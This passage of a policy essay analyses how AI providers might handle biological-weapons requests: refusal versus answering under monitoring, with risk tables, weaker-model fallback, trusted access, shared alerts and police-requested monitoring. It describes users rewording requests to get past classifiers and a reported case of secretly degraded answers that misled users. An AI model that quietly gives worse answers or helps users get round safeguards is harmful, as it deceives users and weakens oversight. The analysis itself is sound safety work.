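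The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Risk if refusing | Risk if watching | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56% | 2.56% | 66% |
| Answering model helps less (H = 2%) | 1.56% | 1.58% | 31% |
| Unmonitored models improve (L = 4%) | 2.76% | 3.16% | 44% |
| Refusals leak more help (R = 2%) | 1.92% | 2.56% | 53% |
| Every refused weapons seeker leaves (m = 100%) | 2.00% | 2.56% | 50% |
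| Nobody leaves a provider that watches (k = 0%) | 1.56% | 2.80% | 61% |

With w at 30 percent, no single change makes watching safer than refusing, but two together can. If H is 2 percent and every refused weapons seeker leaves, refusing gives 2 percent and watching gives 1.58 percent. Answering then adds little risk, because the hosted model helps no more than the unmonitored one they would otherwise use.

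Of the inputs that matter most, w and the gap between H and L are the least known. The value of w is the chance that the provider notices the user and reports him, and that the police reach him in time. For w to reach 66 percent, each of these three steps would have to work about 87 percent of the time. No public case shows all three working for a biological plot. H and L depend on how much a better model helps someone do laboratory work, and no trial has compared current hosted and open-weight models.

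Nobody has measured m or k either, but they matter less than the attention they get suggests. If refusals cause no displacement, so that m equals k at 30 percent, the break-even is 77.5 percent. If refusals drive everybody away, the break-even is 50 percent, which is still a demanding target for watching.

The calculation leaves out people who give up when a model refuses them. Their chance of success is zero, so including them would make refusing look better. It also covers only one attempt, which understates the benefit of watching, because prison keeps a weapons seeker from trying again and a refusal doesn't. If everyone who failed and remained free tried once more at the same odds, the total chance of success would be about 3.1 percent with refusing and 4.5 percent with watching. Refusing would still be safer, though by a proportionally smaller margin.

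### Refusing and still investigating

A provider can refuse a request and still look into the person who made it, as Anthropic did in the case of the virology platform.

Investigating refused users gives them no extra help, so it is hard to object to on safety grounds. But it lowers the total risk only slightly. If it raised r from 10 to 50 percent, the risk under refusal would fall from 1.56 to 1.40 percent. The risk could never fall below 1.2 percent, because that part comes from people who have gone to unmonitored models.

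Honest users lose out when a classifier blocks them by mistake, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* accordingly states that a block doesn't by itself mean that someone has broken the rules. The company may warn users it suspects of a violation, or limit or suspend their accounts. A sensible trigger for an investigation would be further evidence, such as a user repeatedly rewording a refused request or having a link to an institution that worries the provider.

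### Passing the request to a weaker model

Fable 5's fallback gives the user an answer, but from a model that knows less. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Users can turn switching off, but a block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

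Greenblatt had suggested something similar for doubtful cases. Human reviewers might have time for only the most suspicious 0.2 percent of requests, but a provider could reject the top 2 percent or send them to a model too weak to help much with bioterrorism. This lets a provider act on weak suspicion without accusing anybody, and an honest student sent to the weaker model still gets an answer.

The same formula can show how little the weaker model must help weapons seekers for answering and watching to be as safe as refusing. Suppose 45 percent of them end up on unmonitored models, between the figures for refusing and watching. Those who stay have a 1.5 percent chance of success with the weaker model, and detection stops 20 percent of them. The risk is 0.45 × 2% + 0.55 × 1.5% × 0.8, or 1.56 percent, the same as for refusing. With those guesses, a provider could keep more people in view and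 annoy fewer biologists without raising the risk. If the weaker model gave a 2.5 percent chance instead, the risk would be 2 percent.

Handing blocked biology requests to a weaker model works only if that model is weak at the dangerous part of the task. Opus 5, which takes over these requests, may not be weak at it, because it wrote the orthopoxvirus grant application.

A weapons seeker who sees the switch also learns that something he typed set off the classifier, and he can edit it and try again. Greenblatt raises this problem and suggests that the provider watch for people who keep testing the limits and ban them. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for such blocks in some other areas. It says biology is one of the areas where it wrongly blocks the fewest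 requests. A student whose innocent question is wrongly blocked still pays, and the charge is presumably too small to deter a state laboratory.

### Giving worse answers in secret

A provider could avoid tipping off the user by quietly making the answers worse. Anthropic tried something similar for AI research when it launched Fable. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, describes the episode in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. Anthropic had listed the areas its safeguards covered, but for AI research it used a different mechanism that misled users by giving them worse help without telling them. After many complaints, Anthropic dropped the measure. Its help page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among the requests it visibly sends to another model.

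For biological weapons, the argument for keeping refusals secret is uncomfortably good. A weapons seeker who doesn't know he has been refused has no reason to leave or reword his question. Suppose he is as likely to leave as he would be with an answering model (k = 30%), gets no more real help than from a refusing one (H = 1%), and is detected as often as under watching (w = 30%). The risk is then 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 1% × 0.7, or 1.09 percent, which is lower than under either refusing or watching.

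That figure depends on the practice staying secret. Once people know that a provider does this, as they soon did with Fable, a careful weapons seeker will compare the answers with another model's and leave if they differ. Honest users are left with a service that might be deceiving them. Lambert writes that the silent manipulation damaged Lambert's trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have, and expects users who lack clear information about a model to develop less safe ways of working with it. Lambert now finds it easy to tell when Fable is restricted and to work around the restriction.

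Deceptive answers are more dangerous to bystanders in biology. A doctor or vaccine researcher wrongly flagged by a classifier would get a subtly bad answer with no warning and might act on it. Most flags are false, so most people who got bad advice would be innocent. After an open refusal, they would at least know to look elsewhere.

A narrower version is easier to defend. A provider could decline openly without explaining which part of the request triggered the classifier. Users would know they hadn't received a full answer, and a weapons seeker would learn less about how to get around the block.

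### Trusted access

Secrecy and weaker models work around the problem of not knowing who the user is, while trusted access addresses it directly. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same question about a virus can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and that any context in the chat comes from the user, who may be lying. A person can also break a dangerous question into several ordinary ones. Systems that judge only the text therefore refuse some honest people and help some dishonest ones.

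Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and letting people unlock categories of answers by proving who they are. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, would unlock the moderately risky categories, while the riskiest would require something like an official certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. In doubtful cases the system could answer but keep fuller records and review the answer before the user sees it, a limited form of answering and watching.

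If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing and some gain access. Safety need not suffer if the checks deter nearly all dishonest users. Wybitul estimates that a much broader rule, requiring verification for every question about pathogens, would affect about 0.85 percent of requests.

OpenAI's scheme is for organisations, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe research that fits the institution's mission. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees the access. The customer must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. This brings in people who can see things OpenAI can't. A laboratory manager, for example, may know that nobody in the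 group works on the toxin a colleague has been asking about.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, to American business customers in April 2026. It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's description of its special access programme for the life sciences states that it still blocks some requests from vetted customers.

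Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 professional biologists were still limited to its Opus models, although Anthropic was working with the US government on access to its stronger Mythos class. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model, but its safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse.

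Greenblatt's assumptions come closest to holding under trusted access, where the provider knows the customer's name, keeps records, and can report someone the authorities could find. Trusted access also weakens the most common complaint behind the displacement argument, because a verified virologist has much less reason to switch to an open-weight model. If most honest specialists can get access this way, a provider can keep refusing everyone else without driving much good research to models nobody monitors.

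Giving fuller help to approved applicants does little about weapons seekers. Few will apply, so the provider still refuses most of them and can't see what they do if they leave. The danger shifts to insiders who qualify, because they get nearly full help and their questions look like part of their jobs. Greenblatt's 5 percent chance of detection per request is probably too optimistic for them, and the provider has to rely on their employers to notice.

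Verification also excludes some legitimate researchers. A certificate that exists in one country may not exist in another, and Wybitul suggests that providers approve such cases by hand until they find a better method. Scientists at small universities, like the virologist in Taiwan who couldn't use OpenAI's scheme, may still go to open-weight models. Linking real names to questions about disease also creates a sensitive record, and Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance.

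Companies that handle secret research often don't want a provider to store their questions. Anthropic is developing a system that runs automated monitoring on data kept in the customer's own infrastructure. That would suit a drug company worried about trade secrets, but it would be a less convincing safeguard if the customer itself were the concern, as it was with the laboratories in Anthropic's threat report.

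### Sharing alerts between companies

Sharing flags would help most against a weapons seeker who spreads his questions over several hosted models, as Boko Haram's members did. Suppose he makes 100 requests, each has a 5 percent chance of raising a flag, and a provider looks closely at an account after three flags. If all 100 go to one provider, the chance of three or more flags is about 88 percent. If he sends 20 to each of five providers that don't share flags, the chance that at least one of them gets three or more is about 32 percent. If the five pooled their flags and could tell that the accounts belonged to one person, the chance would return to 88 percent.

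Sharing findings between providers would therefore recover much of the visibility a provider loses when a refused user moves to a competitor. It also wouldn't require any provider to change what its models answer. Anthropic already shares some of what it finds, as it did in the virology case. When an app studio used several companies' models to run fake dating profiles, Anthropic passed the relevant details to those companies.

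These were finished investigations of large operations. Sharing early, uncertain flags about individuals would be much harder to justify. If one company wrongly suspected a student, every company could end up treating them as a suspect, and the student might never learn why. Matching accounts is also difficult when people sign up with different email addresses, so the providers that checked identity most carefully would contribute the most useful data.

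Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, American banks that register with the Treasury have legal protection when they share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. AI companies could ask Congress for a similar rule for sharing information about users, perhaps limited to those whom a human reviewer has already judged dangerous. That limit would exclude most false alarms, but also the weak signals that are most useful to pool.

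Sharing alerts works only among companies that join, and nobody would send an alert about someone using a local model. Joining would close off one easy route and perhaps push a few more people towards routes the company can't see.

### Keeping an account open for the police

When an American bank wants to close a suspicious account, investigators sometimes ask it to keep the account open so they can follow the money. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, issued guidance on these requests in 2007. Under it, the police should ask in writing and for no more than six months at a time, though they can renew the request. The bank decides whether to agree, and it still has to report suspicious activity. A law that took effect in January 2021 protects a bank from liability under the anti-money-laundering rules for keeping an account open as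 the police asked.

An AI provider could keep a suspected weapons seeker's account open and monitor it instead of banning him. Anthropic learned more about the virology platform after its operator got around the ban, which suggests that investigators might also learn more from an account that stays open.

The bank precedent's most useful lesson for AI is that a provider can keep a suspect's account open and watch him without answering his dangerous questions. It could go on refusing them, or pass them to a weaker model, and change nothing else. The suspect would have no new reason to leave. The police would see what he tried to find out, and the provider would give him almost nothing.

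Answering and watching at the request of police would also fix the weakest step in monitoring, which is getting the information to someone who can act on it. A provider that watches a user on its own initiative may never tell anyone, as happened with ChatGPT's poison questions. When the police make the request, they are already paying attention, have the power to search a house, and can combine the conversations with purchase and phone records.

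Answering and watching would still carry serious risks. If the suspect attacked someone while his account was open, the provider would have to explain why it had kept serving a person it considered dangerous. It would lack the legal protection that banks have, and Tumbler Ridge shows how such a decision looks after an attack. Reading a customer's conversations because the police asked could also make the company an agent of the government, in which case American courts would probably require a warrant. That requirement is reasonable when there is a named suspect, and it is a good safeguard against using the scheme to watch people whose questions are merely odd.

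The arrangement would also have to stay rare. If providers routinely left dangerous accounts open, weapons seekers would learn to take an undisturbed account as a sign that they might be being watched. Like police requests for stored chats, the arrangement also helps only once the police already suspect someone.
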